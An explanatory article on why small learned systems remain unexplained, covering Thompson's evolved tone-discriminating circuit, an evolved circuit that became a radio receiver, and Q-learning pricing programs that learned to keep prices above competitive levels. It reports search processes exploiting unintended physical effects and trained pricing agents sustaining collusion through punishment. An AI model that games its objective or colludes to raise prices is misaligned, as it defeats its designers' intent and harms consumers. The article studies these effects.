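# Unexplained behaviour in simple learned systems

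## What it means for a simple learned system to be unexplained

A learned system is a program or device, such as a spam filter or the model behind a chatbot, whose behaviour comes from automatic adjustment against a score or data rather than from rules that a person wrote. The numbers or settings that the adjustment changes are the system's parameters, and the largest systems have hundreds of billions of them. Researchers have had difficulty explaining the behaviour of both large and simple systems, although people often blame the difficulty on size. Simple systems are those with few parameters, or with one narrow task and no general ability to reason. Two that researchers had difficulty explaining were a circuit of 100 logic cells and a pricing table of 3,375 numbers. Opacity means that people cannot explain a system's behaviour, whether or not they can see all its parts. They usually don't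 know the mechanism, which is the series of internal steps that turns the system's input into its output.

### Training as adjustment against a score

Suppose a courier firm wants to forecast how long a delivery round will take. It has a pile of past records and a formula with three parameters:

minutes = a × kilometres + b × stops + c

A program, rather than a person, sets a, b and c. It starts with all three at 1 and takes a record of a 4-kilometre round with 2 stops that took 25 minutes. The formula gives 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, which is 18 minutes short. The program scores the formula by the square of that error, 324, and calculates how the score would change if each parameter moved a little. Raising a lowers the score most, because the formula multiplies a by 4. Raising b helps half as much, and raising c a quarter as much. The program takes a small step in those proportions, to a = 2.44, b =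 1.72 and c = 1.36. The formula now gives 14.56 minutes, which reduces the error to 10.44 minutes. The program repeats this across the records, going through them many times, until no small step lowers the score. Engineers call this procedure gradient descent, and they train most neural networks with some version of it.

Even with only three parameters, training can produce different formulas that fit the records equally well. Suppose every recorded round has exactly one stop for every two kilometres. The records then determine the sum a + b/2, but not a and b separately. If the best fit is 5.25 minutes per kilometre plus 6 minutes at the depot, training from the starting values above ends at a = 4, b = 2.5 and c = 6. If a starts at 0 and b at 8, training ends at a = 1, b = 8.5 and c = 6. The two formulas agree on every recorded round and on any test that uses similar rounds. For a 10-kilometre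 round with a single stop, however, one formula gives 48.5 minutes and the other gives 24.5. The changed ratio of stops to distance is an example of a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use. The score does not measure how either formula behaves under such a shift.

A neural network is a longer formula made of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds the products and a constant, and transforms the total. A common type, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), passes on the total if it is above zero and otherwise passes on zero. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, compares this rule to a simple tax, with nothing due below a threshold and a bill that rises in a straight line above it. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. For any input, some units are on, meaning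 they pass on a positive total, and the rest are off. The network reduces to a plain formula like the courier's as long as that pattern holds, but ten units can have up to 1,024 patterns.

Two other ways of training need no list of right answers. In reinforcement learning, which produced the pricing table, an agent acts and receives a number called a reward. The training program then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In evolutionary search, which produced the circuit, a program generates a population of candidates, scores each one, discards the worst and copies the rest with random changes. It repeats this for as many generations as the experimenter can run, without calculating which way to step.

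### An old worry

Alan Turing sketched early forms of both methods in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly through reward and punishment. He compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He had taught one such machine a few things, but did not consider the experiment a real success.

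Turing observed that rewards and punishments carry little information, roughly no more than their number. A very large number of different behaviours would probably satisfy the teacher, so a teacher who only gives scores gets some behaviour that scores well without having specified which. Turing also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at each moment.

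Turing was arguing against Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could do only what people know how to order it to do. Turing answered that machines surprised him all the time. He attributed the opposite view to the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact knows all its consequences at once. Elsewhere in the paper he described a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its response to an untried number. The program had learned nothing, and Turing could read it because he had set it up. His challenge shows how little storage a program needs to be unpredictable to an observer who has only its inputs and outputs.

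Ten years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener turned the same observation into a warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that people might take years or generations to understand a machine's behaviour, long after it had finished its task, even if they could in principle understand any machine they were able to build. His example was a checkers program that gave numerical weights to factors such as pieces won and mobility, and paused now and then to work out which weighting best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such techniques leave designers without an "effective understanding" of many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions. If they cannot intervene in time, he wrote, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine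 is the one they really want.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned, published a rebuttal in *Science* in September 1960. The Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel* dates his work on machine learning from 1949. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints the rebuttal's best-known passage, in which he wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, only what people put into it comes out. In his view, any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

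Samuel and Wiener can both be right about the checkers player. Samuel wrote the rule that adjusted the weights, so in one sense he put everything in. But he did not choose the weights. They came from applying his rule to the games, and he could know them only by doing the machine's sums himself or reading off the result. Turing had already made this distinction when he explained how a machine with fixed rules can learn. The machine's rules of operation stay the same, and learning changes only lesser rules that are valid temporarily. Samuel's argument concerns the source of the behaviour, while Wiener asked whether anybody would know the behaviour in time to act. People may not know it in time even if the machine has no will. Wiener's own examples were of literal obedience, such as a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that fills up with unsaleable bottles until its owner is bankrupt.

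Given the evidence available in 1960, however, Samuel had a good case. Wiener himself could explain why the checkers programs played the endgame clumsily, which was their chief weakness. They kept one strategy throughout, and counting pieces matters less when few are left on the board. Someone who knew the short list of factors could still reason about the play. The statistician Good (1962) nonetheless thought the cliché that computers do only what people program them to do was becoming less convincing, now that they played checkers and proved elementary theorems. Samuel never changed his mind. In comments he drafted for a colleague, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears largely unjustified and objected to blaming the computer for human failings.

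Wiener's warning depends heavily on speed, but researchers can study a small trained system stored on a disk for years. If they still cannot explain it, slowness is not the only reason.

### Secrecy, expertise and mismatch

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) separates three reasons people fail to understand a system. A company or government may keep the system secret, in which case disclosure or an outside audit would help. The viewer may lack the training to read code or mathematics, in which case education or a hired expert would help. The third reason is a mismatch between what mathematical optimisation produces and the way people reason. Gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the error, whether or not the resulting steps correspond to concepts people have words for, so an expert with full access can still be unable to explain the numbers.

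Small systems are useful because they let researchers rule out other reasons a behaviour is unexplained. Anyone can print out a few hundred parameters and give them to specialists. Turing's sixteen-figure puzzle would no longer be opaque if specialists had the program listing, because the listing was the secret that he had and his challengers did not. A case of mismatch should remain unexplained even after specialists have all the parameters.

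Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished three kinds of transparency, the opposite of opacity. A model is simulatable if a person can use the input and parameters to work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree is labelled "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, such as that training will always arrive at one solution.

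Lipton did not think that older, familiar models pass these tests automatically. A long enough list of rules, or a linear formula with enough terms, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Weights can also be hard to interpret. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Lipton credits linear models with a proof that they have a single solution, but the proof requires a condition that the courier's records do not meet, because stops and kilometres always rise together in them.

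Later writers have blurred Lipton's three categories. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats them as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This nesting does not hold under Lipton's definitions. A person can work through a neural network of a dozen parameters with pencil and paper and get the right output every time without knowing what any unit stands for or why training arrived at those values. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" for a process from input to output that is open to scrutiny, a definition that leaves out training.

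### Four questions

For any learned system, then, it is worth asking four things separately:

1. Can people see every part of it?
2. Can they predict how it will behave in new conditions?
3. Do they know its mechanism?
4. Do they know why training produced this system, and not another that scores as well?

A person who can see all the parts of a learned system may still not know how it will behave. They can run it on any input they choose, but this shows only what it does on the inputs they try. The 2018 journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the hypothetical example of a photograph collection in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier trained on it might label anything orange a basketball, and would still do very well on further photographs from the same collection. Colour here is a shortcut, a signal that predicts the right answer in the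 training data but that the designers did not intend the system to use. Even if all the classifier's parameters are visible, none of them is labelled "orange".

A person can predict what a system will do without knowing its mechanism. Turing's teacher can predict the pupil's behaviour fairly well but has little idea what produces it. A dispatcher at the courier firm who had used the formula for years could guess its output on ordinary rounds to the minute, but could not tell from those rounds whether b was 2.5 or 8.5.

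Knowing how a system works also doesn't tell you how it came to work that way. Someone who reads a = 4, b = 2.5 and c = 6 knows everything about how the formula works, but it has those values rather than the other set because of the starting point, and if nobody recorded that, the reason is lost. Søgaard makes the same point about neural networks with only two parameters. They train on examples in a random order that nobody stores, and the final values can depend on the order. He calls this training-opacity and distinguishes it from inference-opacity, where experts who inspect a network cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. To show that the two are independent, he imagines two networks with the same mechanism but different histories, one that reached its final state through training and another that got the same state by a lucky draw of its random starting values.

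A system can also be unexplained when the origin of each parameter is known. Naive Bayes, an old method for sorting text, sets each parameter by counting, say, how often a word occurs in favourable reviews. Anyone can check where a single parameter came from, but Søgaard argues that nobody can follow how a million of them combine to classify a text.

Each question also calls for its own kind of evidence. To show that they can predict a system, researchers have to write down a forecast before the test, for conditions unlike those of training. A claim about mechanism is more convincing when altering one part of the system changes its behaviour in the way the claim implies. To learn why training gave one result and not another, researchers have to train again with something changed. A plausible explanation fitted to the behaviour afterwards meets none of these standards.

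Søgaard thinks that the mechanisms of small systems can be understood. He takes a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree, adds one property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. He argues that nonlinearity does not make it opaque, and gives an example that chains two rules. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it alone. The second multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3 if the result is above 15, and otherwise leaves it alone. A patient reader can work out that the chain returns x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 beyond. Of the properties he tries, only size makes the mechanism opaque. He found no counterexample in the literature, so he proposes a "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque, though he says he has no proof.

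Whether the hypothesis can be tested depends on what "small" means. Søgaard ties it to what a person can hold in short-term memory, and by that measure a network of a few hundred parameters is large, though engineers would call it tiny. The hypothesis is true by definition if "small" means "small enough to follow", but if it means below a fixed number of parameters, the hypothesis becomes an empirical claim that one circuit or network of that size that nobody can follow could refute.

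## An evolved circuit that told two tones apart

The best-known candidate for such a counterexample is an electronic circuit that a computer evolved on a 100-cell corner of a chip. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described it in a 1996 conference paper, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. He wanted to see what an evolutionary search would build if it didn't have to follow human engineers' rules. The circuit's only task is to output 5 volts when it receives one audio tone and 0 volts when it receives another. Anyone with the file can read all 1,800 bits that define the circuit, but how it tells the tones apart is still partly unknown.

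### The experiment

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) that a computer can rewire by writing to memory on the chip. It has 4,096 cells in a 64 by 64 grid. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR, and exchanges signals with its four neighbours. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner, with one input and one output in fixed places. Eighteen bits set what each cell computes and where its signals go, so a string of 1,800 bits specifies a whole circuit. These bits are the system's parameters, and the number of possible strings has 542 digits.

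The two tones were square waves, which jump back and forth between a high and a low voltage. At 10 kHz the wave stays high for 50 microseconds (millionths of a second), and at 1 kHz for 500. An engineer would normally time these pulses against a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. The cells are also much too fast to serve as timers in any obvious way. Each one responds in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so a signal could pass through all 100 in turn before even 1% of the shorter pulse had gone by. Many people thought the task could not be done with those parts.

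The search began with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each one into the real chip and played it ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage over each burst, and the score was proportional to

| k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts) |

A circuit scored well if its average output differed between the tones, whichever tone gave the higher output. Thompson had to choose k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. With both set to 1, small measurement effects gave the copying circuits an advantage, and the search got stuck on them. Earlier runs had also failed, because the score depended only on whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, so very small improvements did not raise it.

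The best string of each generation passed unchanged into the next. The other 49 were offspring of parents chosen by rank. Many combined parts of two parents, and they had an average of 2.7 random changes each. Testing one circuit took five seconds, so a generation took about four minutes and the run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, and the best of them put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best circuit was copying its input. By generation 1,100, it held almost steady at 5 volts for the low tone but still copied the high one. Later circuits lost this pattern but scored better, with ragged waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and the output did not visibly change after that.

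A logic cell is a small group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output is normally fully high or fully low. Designers follow rules that let them ignore intermediate voltages, such as allowing feedback loops only under the control of a clock. The search followed no such rules and scored circuits only on their output, so it could keep any electrical behaviour that raised the score, including behaviour that the chip's designers had taken care to make irrelevant.

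### The cells that mattered

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson first traced every path that could lead to the output, which left about half of the cells. A program then picked cells at random and clamped them, fixing their outputs at 0 or 1. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another. Some cells had too little influence for the program to detect, but clamping several of them together noticeably harmed performance. For those, Thompson watched an oscilloscope for minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes. He ended with a working core of 32 cells.

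Some of the cells that Thompson could not clamp without affecting the circuit had no wired path to the output. Clamping one in the top left corner had a slight effect, adding stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping one at the bottom right severely damaged the circuit's performance, although that cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson thought that these cells probably affected their immediate neighbours, and suggested the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling as possible routes, but he had not tested either.

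Popular accounts often get these details wrong. Science Frontiers (1998), summarising a report in *Science*, correctly gave 32 gates out of 100. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gives 37 and attributes the unconnected cells' effect to "magnetic flux". Another version also gives 37 gates, five of them unconnected, and cites Davidson's *New Scientist* article *Creatures from primordial silicon* (1997). The figure may come from adding the five unconnected cells to Thompson's 32, or it may describe another circuit, since Davidson's article opens with one that tells the spoken words "go" and "stop" apart. Retellings also tend to say that the circuit failed when any unconnected cell was switched off, but Thompson found that most of the damage came from one of them. Even *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a scholarly collection of such stories, presents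 electromagnetic coupling as an established fact.

### Heat, cold and a new patch of silicon

During the run the chip's case stayed within about 5°C of 31.2°C. At 31.2°C the finished circuit gave a steady high output for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady low one for any below 1.6 kHz, so both tones had a good margin. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and separately cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. Heating moved the crossover between low and high output to higher frequencies, and cooling moved it to lower ones. At 43.0°C the output for the high tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time, and at 23.5°C the output for the low tone rose to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. The circuit worked perfectly over a range of 10°C and made occasional errors a few degrees outside it, so it was less fragile than the 2018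 collection suggests by saying that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score there, so it did depend on its particular piece of silicon, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect. The search restored perfect performance after 100 more generations, whereas first reaching it had taken about 4,100. Thompson planned to score future candidates on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, hoping to evolve circuits that would work on any chip of that type.

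### Idle during the pulse

In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell tried to explain the circuit properly. They did not assume that it would divide into parts with separate functions, as designed circuits do, and some of their methods were closer to neuroscience than to electronics.

They first treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate and drew the circuit as a logic diagram, which they divided into parts A, B and C. The circuit contains several feedback loops with no clock to control them. In many of the gates, one input can determine the output by itself, as a 0 does for an AND gate. When the circuit's input goes high, a cascade of these gates breaks every loop in parts A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates there reach fixed values, which they keep until the input goes low. Part C is a feedback loop that can hold a steady high or low, and it produces the circuit's output.

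Thompson and Layzell then replaced the tones with single pulses, which the search had never used. The circuit still gave the right answers. A short pulse left the output high and a long one left it low. The length of the gap between pulses didn't matter as long as it was at least 200 nanoseconds. So the circuit responds to how long the input stays high, and only indirectly to frequency. The output changes only after the pulse ends, and settles within 200 nanoseconds.

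How the circuit measured the pulse's length was very hard to explain. Parts A and B stop changing 20 nanoseconds into the pulse, and part C isn't changing either. For a 1 kHz tone, the circuit then does nothing for almost 500 microseconds, yet a fifth of a microsecond after the pulse ends, its output correctly reflects the pulse's length.

The two researchers found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals one at a time to an outside pin. This sometimes spoiled the circuit's behaviour, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked, and none was active during a pulse. They built a detector from two of the chip's own cells to check for circulating electrical glitches too short to see from outside, but they found none.

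They also tried to reproduce the behaviour in simulation, using many different delays and stray capacitances. The simulated circuit settled within a few tens of nanoseconds, as the real one did, but it never told the pulses apart. They then built the circuit from separate chips, imitating the way the FPGA makes its gates and the relative delays between them, but this version also failed.

The researchers learned more by going back to the first circuit in the evolutionary run that had responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. They differed only in details such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell did not use. The change that first made the circuit sensitive to time therefore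 had no effect on its logic, so studying the logic more carefully would not have revealed it.

Thompson and Layzell could explain much of the final circuit. The length of the pulse somehow alters the state from which part A starts when the pulse ends. Part A then begins to oscillate, and its first 100 nanoseconds differ between long and short pulses. Parts B and C turn that difference into a steady output, and the researchers understood this stage well enough to simulate it. That stage depends heavily on the delays along the connections from A to B and C. The unconnected cells all lie on or right beside the routes of these signals, and changing the delays in the simulation had an effect similar to clamping those cells. The cells therefore fine-tune some sensitive delays, a less mysterious role than the retellings suggest.

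Thompson and Layzell could not identify what stores the length of the pulse. They ruled out circulating signals, including glitches and the slow beats that arise when two fast oscillations overlap. They also ruled out metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1, and the chip's warming from its own current. They guessed that some part of the chip was unintentionally holding charge, an effect called parasitic capacitance, and that this charge slowly built up or drained during the pulse, but they said they could not yet be sure.

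The circuit is not a clean counterexample to Søgaard's hypothesis that no small model has an opaque mechanism. Specialists had every parameter and still could not fully explain the circuit, but they were missing a fact about the silicon that the 1,800 bits do not contain and that a better instrument might have revealed. The same bits did not work in a simulation or on other hardware, so a person can have every parameter of a small system without seeing the whole system.

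### Ruling out one kind of failure

Thompson and Layzell also asked whether anyone could safely use a circuit like this in a product. Even simple systems with feedback can work normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, perhaps permanently, with no outside cause. The search had tested each candidate for only five seconds, so it could easily have selected a circuit with this fault.

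Thompson and Layzell concluded, without knowing how the circuit stored the length of a pulse, that long-term faults caused by abnormal patterns in its loops were highly unlikely. Whenever the input goes high, it forces the gates into a stable state that the logic diagram predicts. With a 10 kHz tone this happens 10,000 times a second, so an abnormal pattern has less than a tenth of a millisecond to develop before the next reset removes it. This argument depends on knowing what the gates do when the input is high, which Thompson and Layzell had established by logic, measurement and simulation.

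An engineer who doesn't fully understand a system can still pick the failure that matters most and look for a reason why it cannot happen, which may take far less knowledge than a full explanation. The reasoning for this circuit was not quite a proof. It assumes that the input keeps going high, and it covers only the state of the logic, while the circuit evidently also has some physical memory that the logic diagram leaves out. It also does not rule out failures caused by heat or ageing, which Thompson and Layzell treated as a separate problem.

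### The evolved radio

Layzell evolved another set of circuits that behaved unexpectedly, using ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. Bird and Layzell reported the results in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* in 2002. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave on its own. It had to run at 25 kHz without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded any output of reasonable strength, even noise, to get the search started.

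Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but on an oscilloscope their signals were weak and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. They seemed to be amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which stayed stable just long enough to pass the 2-millisecond test. The circuit board's tracks served as an aerial and, because they were connected to an open switch, gave the circuits the very high input resistance that a receiver needs. The output voltage of many of these circuits rose when someone held a hand near them.

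Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, retell this as a single circuit that turned out to be a radio receiver. They use it as an example of a search that exploits its surroundings, which is fair, but Bird and Layzell could describe how the radios worked. They had more difficulty explaining the ten circuits that oscillated as Layzell wanted. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and simulations that included all the expected parasitic capacitance did not oscillate. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again once reloaded, whether the iron was on or off, but not if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuits depended on some initial condition, such as a charge left by that sequence.

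### Later attempts

Research of this kind nearly stopped when Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, to which Thompson's chip belonged. Xilinx had published what every configuration bit in the series did, but manufacturers kept this information secret for later chips. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, could resume the research because other engineers had reverse-engineered the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. They evolved an oscillator on it and copied the result to three more chips of the same model. On two of them it gave no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero, and normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. This oscillator depended much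 more on its particular chip than Thompson's circuit did on the patch of silicon where it evolved, though the task and the hardware were different.

Whitley and colleagues were still working on a tone discriminator at the time. The documentation of their open-source software, *BitstreamEvolution*, lists ways to score a circuit on its pulse count and on how much its signal varies, but none for telling tones apart. A year later, a separate project described in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) evolved a tone discriminator on an iCE40 to replicate Thompson's experiment. Its set-up could reconfigure the chip over 130 times as often as previous approaches. *Evolution in Materio* reports a discriminator for tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz evolved in liquid crystal instead of on a logic chip, although some attempts failed.

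Other researchers have repeated the experiment, but a new circuit on different hardware cannot show what stored the pulse length in the original. Bird and Layzell still described parasitic capacitance as a possibility in 2002, and nobody seems to have published a fuller explanation since.

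## Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

The pricing programs that economists began to argue about in 2020 have no hidden physical part, unlike Thompson's circuit, whose 1,800 bits left out whatever in the silicon stored the pulse length. Each program is a table of 3,375 numbers, with a row for each of 225 situations and a column for each of 15 prices, and it gives the same prices on any computer. After training, the program finds the row for its current situation and charges the price with the highest number. Anyone with a printout of the table can look up the same price. When economists trained pairs of these programs against each other in a simulated market, most pairs settled on prices well above the competitive level. Researchers still disagree about what keeps the prices there.

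### How training fills the table

The programs learn by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that Watkins proposed in 1989. Each number in the table, called a Q-value, estimates the total profit from charging a given price in a given situation and then the best-rated price in every later situation. Later profits count for less, because each round of delay multiplies a profit by a discount factor, δ, which is 0.95 in this market. A profit of 0.32 in every round forever is therefore worth 0.32 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.4.

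After each round the program updates a single number, the one for the situation it was in and the price it charged:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × highest value in the next situation's row)

The learning rate, α, sets how far one round can move the estimate. Suppose it is 0.15, and that both firms charged 1.78 in the last round. In the row for that situation, the program's value for charging 1.62 is 6.40. The program now tries 1.62 while its rival stays at 1.78. It earns 0.35, when it would have earned 0.32 by staying at 1.78 as well. If the highest value in the row for the new situation is 6.00, the update is

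0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.35 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 6.35

The value of cutting the price fell, even though the cut earned more in that round, because it led to a situation with poorer prospects. The other 3,374 numbers in the table did not change. Updates like this can make the table reflect a rival's reactions, although the program contains no model of a rival.

To fill in the rest of the table, the program has to try prices that look bad. At first it picks every price at random, and the share of random choices then shrinks steadily towards zero. Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds the best policy when a single program learns in a world with fixed rules and tries everything often enough. The proof does not cover two programs that learn from each other, because each program's conditions change as the other updates its table.

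### Prices in the simulated market

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies two such programs, each setting prices for one of two identical firms. The firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and they set their prices simultaneously in each round. Customers buy one of the two products or nothing, and a lower price attracts more of them. Each program's situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possibilities.

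Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price of 1.473, neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. At the monopoly price of 1.925, the firms' joint profit is highest, and each firm earns 51% more than at the competitive price. The 15 available prices run from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price.

A collusion index shows where a price lies between the benchmarks:

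collusion index = (price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. A price of 1.775 is 0.302 above the competitive price, and the monopoly price is 0.452 above it, so the index is 0.302 / 0.452, or about 0.67. Calvano and colleagues based their index on profits instead of prices. Their index gives higher values, about 0.87 for the same price, because profit changes little near the monopoly price.

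The experiment covered 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither program's policy had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds, which typically took several hundred thousand to a few million rounds. The average profit index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across the combinations. It was 0.85 in the combination studied most closely, and fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. The programs could not message each other, had no prior information about the market, and were not instructed to cooperate.

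### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues did not think that high prices alone amounted to collusion, because the programs might simply have failed to discover that undercutting pays. To test this, they forced one program in trained pairs to cut its price for a single round, then let both follow their tables again. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In pairs that normally charged 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 on average, whatever the size of the original cut. The program forced to cut first lost 3–4% of its discounted profits on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

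They also had two less direct pieces of evidence. After a small forced cut, both prices fell below the level of the cut before recovering, which seemed more consistent with punishment than with a mechanical return to the earlier prices. And when they removed the programs' memory of past prices, or had them maximize only the current round's profit, profits stayed close to the competitive level, as expected if punishment had kept prices high, since it can't work under either condition. They concluded that the programs had learned to collude and to enforce the high prices by punishing defections.

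The researchers had every number in both tables, but their reading was still an interpretation of behaviour. With only 225 situations to look up, they could predict perfectly what a trained pair would do, and they wrote that "the difficulty lies instead in the description of the strategies". Policies differed so much from session to session that averaging them showed no pattern, even among pairs that had settled on the same prices. The researchers had no description of how the entries worked together that was shorter than the table itself.

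That account matters because economists use "collusion" to mean a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes it worthwhile for each firm to keep its price up, rather than just high prices. If the programs have merely missed a chance to undercut, a firm with better software could take it. Calvano and colleagues argued that firms would soon drop programs that failed so badly, so the authorities would have little to worry about. But if undercutting doesn't pay, the high prices could last. US courts look for an agreement between firms, though some scholars would look for punishment strategies instead.

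### High prices without threats

Abada and Lambin (2023) studied learning programs that operate batteries and found that the programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. They argued that such outcomes could come from imperfect exploration rather than great sophistication. A program that hasn't tested low prices properly won't learn to charge them.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains one way this can happen, using programs that can't punish each other because they have no memory of past rounds. In the simplest game, Alice and Bob each have $2 and choose whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g, and they split it equally. If g is 1.8, each gets $3.60 when both invest and $2 when neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Each player earns more by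 keeping the money, whatever the other does. Yet in simulations with high values of g, Q-learning programs that made 10% of their choices at random ended up investing most of the time.

This happens because each program updates only the estimate for the action it takes. While both programs invest, an occasional experiment with keeping the money pays well, so the estimate for keeping rises above the estimate for investing. One program switches to keeping, the other soon does too, and both then earn only $2. Since they now keep the money in nearly every round, their estimates for keeping fall quickly. They rarely try investing, so its estimate stays near the high value it had when both invested. Investing soon has the higher estimate in both programs, and the cycle begins again. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, because the two programs' errors become correlated through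 their shared history.

They also proved when coupling can occur, for a smoothed version of the game in which both programs start with the same estimates. If the share of random choices is at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g), both programs always end up keeping the money. With g at 1.8 that threshold is two-thirds, far more experimentation than a firm would want to pay for. Coupling also disappears if a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. They showed that coupling can sustain high prices in a pricing game too. But it may not fully explain the 2020 result, because profits in that market were only slightly above the competitive level when the programs had no memory.

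Programs with memory can also get stuck. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) proved in *Learning to Charge More* that a program will charge a high price forever once experimentation ends if two conditions hold. First, the high price must have the highest value in both the row for the current situation and the row for "everyone charged the high price". Second, no other price in the latter row may have a value greater than what the high price would earn if everyone charged it forever. Because the program then never undercuts, it never again updates its values for undercutting, however wrong they are.

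These conditions can arise by luck. If the tables start at zero, all the firms may happen to draw the high price throughout the experimental phase, so that no program ever records the higher profit from undercutting. The same argument applies to the competitive price. Chica and colleagues proved only a very small minimum probability for this route, at most about 1 in 50,000 for two firms with 15 prices, and they do not estimate how often lock-in actually happens. This route also does not match the 2020 experiments. In the sessions that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, random choices alone updated each number about 20 times, so the programs had tried undercutting, but mostly against a rival that was still experimenting too.

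Whether the programs keep prices high seems to depend on what they learn about prices they don't charge. Chica and colleagues cite simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which programs could keep prices near the monopoly level when they updated only their estimate for the price they had charged. The programs priced competitively when they also updated their estimates for the other prices, using the profits those prices would have earned.

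### What a price pattern can show

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, questioned the forced-cut test. They reduced the market to two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one. Each program then faces only four situations and has 16 possible policies, so there are 256 pairs and a computer can check them all.

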